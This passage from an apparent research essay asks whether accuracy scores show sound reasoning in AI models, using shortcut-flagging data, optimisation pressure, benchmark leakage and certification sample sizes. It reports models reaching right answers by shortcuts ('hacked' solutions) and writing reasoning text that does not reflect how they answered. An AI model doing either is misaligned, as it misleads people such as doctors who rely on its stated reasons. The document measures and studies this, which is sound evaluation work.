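Accuracy and derivation-adjusted accuracy put 50 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, but they agree on only five of the ten pairs among the five leading models, as many as expected by chance. All five disagreements are therefore among the leaders. The figure for all 11 models is high because it also includes many easy comparisons, such as GPT-5.5 with GPT-4.1, which got only 10.1% of the answers right.

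The change follows from the identity given at the start, that derivation-adjusted accuracy is accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers reached without a shortcut. Across all 11 models, that share varies about a quarter as much as accuracy (comparing standard deviations on a logarithmic scale), so accuracy largely determines the product. Among the top five, the share varies more than twice as much as accuracy, so their ranking on the adjusted score depends mainly on how often each model took shortcuts.

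The ranking of the top models is uncertain on either measure. With about 320 solutions per model, an accuracy near 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. That is more than the 4.1 points between first place and fifth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also failed to produce a response on 22.7% of the problems.

The way solutions were judged may have helped Gemini rise from fifth to second, but it probably isn't the main reason for its low rate of hacked solutions. No judge voted on its own solutions, so one of Gemini's counted as hacked only if both of the other judges agreed. On a smaller set of problems, a single outside judge flagged 13.4% of Gemini's solutions, close to the panel's 14.1%.

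### From a ranking to a single answer

Even a strong correlation across a wide range of models wouldn't show that a particular right answer has good reasoning behind it. A relation between groups can disappear or reverse among the members of each group. The sociologist W. S. Robinson described this problem in 1950, using US data. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates because immigrants tended to live where literacy was high, yet immigrants themselves were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country.

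Accuracy can help identify which of two models reasons better without helping to identify which of their answers have sound rationales. Suppose model X answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives sound rationales for 60, while model Y manages 80 of each. The more accurate model is also the better reasoner. But suppose 36 of X's sound rationales come with right answers and 24 with wrong ones. X's rationales are then sound for 60% of its right answers (36 of 60) and 60% of its wrong ones (24 of 40). If Y's split is 64 and 16, both of its figures are 80%. For either model, a right answer is no more likely than a wrong one to have a sound rationale.

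Some of the leading models come close to this pattern. Using figures from Ren and colleagues, we can calculate how often the judges flagged a shortcut in solutions with wrong answers. For Claude Opus 4.7, they flagged 21.2% of solutions with right answers and about 20.7% of those with wrong answers. For Qwen3.7-Max, both rates were about 18%. A right answer from either model therefore didn't indicate that the model had avoided a shortcut. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it was a better indication, since the judges flagged 8.2% of solutions with right answers and about 19% of those with wrong answers. The judges' errors may hide a small difference for Claude and Qwen, but are unlikely to hide a large one.

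### What happens when developers optimise for the score

A correlation between accuracy and reasoning scores in the models researchers have tested can fail once developers start choosing models by one of those scores. Suppose a model answers 48% of questions correctly, 38% by derivation and 10% by shortcut. One update would add 3 points of derived answers, and another would add 6 points of shortcut answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the second update, which raises accuracy to 54% rather than 51% but leaves the derived share at 38%. Researchers would not have seen this problem in past models if nobody had selected those models by accuracy.

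Bean and colleagues describe a slower version of this process, in which many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark and the techniques that survive are the ones that suit its questions, even if nobody cheats. Bean and colleagues also note that models' scores dropped significantly on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data. According to Kearns, selective reporting of commercial models' results has similarly distorted comparisons on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

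Optimisation can improve both accuracy and reasoning quality. Successive GPT and Gemini models became more accurate and took fewer shortcuts, and training that rewards only the final answer can strengthen sound reasoning when answers are hard to guess. Whether both improve depends on whether good reasoning is the easiest way to raise accuracy.

Developers can optimise for a rationale score too, so replacing label accuracy with one wouldn't remove the problem. After training on written rationales, the visual-persuasion models produced acceptable explanations almost as often for wrong labels as for right ones. A score is most trustworthy when it comes from new questions and a grader that the developer hasn't used in training.

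### Ranking models and choosing between them

Label accuracy works well for sorting models of very different ability. In the solution-hacking study, whenever two models were more than 4.1 points apart in accuracy, the more accurate one also had the higher derivation-adjusted accuracy. The necessary lead varies by task, and in the law exams even 17 points wasn't always enough. Anyone who uses label accuracy to rank models' reasoning should therefore check how large a lead is enough, using at least a few models in the same subject.

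To choose among the leading models, researchers need to assess the reasoning directly, on a large set of problems. Suppose two models' true derivation-adjusted accuracies are 41.7% and 38.0%, like the measured scores of Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5. Researchers would need about 2,700 problems per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if they gave both models the same problems, because a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

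Difficult written problems may help. In the school reading tests that Schult and Sparfeldt analysed, multiple-choice questions measured average pupils more precisely, while written questions were more precise for the weakest and strongest. This may be because such tests have too few very difficult multiple-choice questions, not because the format itself is limited.

### Relying on the reasons

To decide whether to trust one explanation, a user needs s, the share of right answers with sound reasoning, measured on similar problems. It also matters whether the user already knows the answer is right. For GPT-5.5 on the hard science problems, an answer known to be right had a 79% chance of being free of shortcuts, while an unchecked answer had only a 38% chance of being both right and free of shortcuts. On easy textbook problems, where the judges flagged very few solutions, the risk in trusting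 an explanation would be much lower.

Certification is more demanding because people will rely on many explanations, often without checking them. A hospital that wants a system whose written reasons doctors will read before they act should have experts review a random sample of explanations from its own kind of cases. If 59 explanations behind right answers are all sound, the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such explanations are sound, because a system at exactly 95% would pass this test less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). If one explanation is faulty, the same conclusion requires a sample of 93. Showing that at least 99% are sound takes 299 explanations with no faults.

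The hospital also needs to know how often a wrong diagnosis comes with a convincing explanation. Label accuracy counts such a case as an error but doesn't show whether a doctor would notice it. If doctors will treat the explanation as an account of how the system reached its diagnosis, experts' approval isn't enough either, since a sound rationale can be unfaithful. The hospital would have to change the evidence the explanation cites and see whether the diagnosis changes.

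### Do reasons matter when people can check the result?

Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reported the views of Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics.

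Bubeck says OpenAI wants to build models that solve problems that matter and speed up science. He finds it "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to explain away their successes. He rejects studies by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on surprisingly simple tasks. He attributes those failures to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it.

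Mitchell agrees that reasoning models work, and that the importance of their inner process depends on the use. Her example is AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structure. Scientists don't know what statistical associations it relies on, but its predictions seem to work. But she argues that to trust a system, including in fields where they can't verify the results, people need it to get the right answer for the right reason. She adds that the text a model writes before answering doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached the answer, and that much of it isn't useful.

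Other researchers told Quanta Magazine about evidence for that last point. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps that models with public weights wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer. These results are about faithfulness. They don't show that the models' finished arguments are unsound, because a proof can be valid even if the notes that preceded it were meaningless.

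Mathematics supports Bubeck less directly than it seems to, because anyone who checks a proof is checking the reasons. AlphaFold's predicted structures are a better example of results people can use without reasons, since experiments can test them. In both cases, the check has to cover everything people will rely on. A matching final number isn't enough if they also intend to reuse the derivation.

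A check also covers only the case at hand. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, argues that a system should apply a procedure reliably, whatever people call it. Gemini's rule for one coloured-grid puzzle fitted every example but failed on the next grid. If each new result is easy to check, users can catch such failures as they occur, and Bubeck's approach works. Where a check is slow or comes too late, as with a diagnosis that a doctor must act on today, Mitchell's concern applies in full. The doctor has to decide based on the model's reasons, and a high accuracy score doesn't show that those reasons are good.
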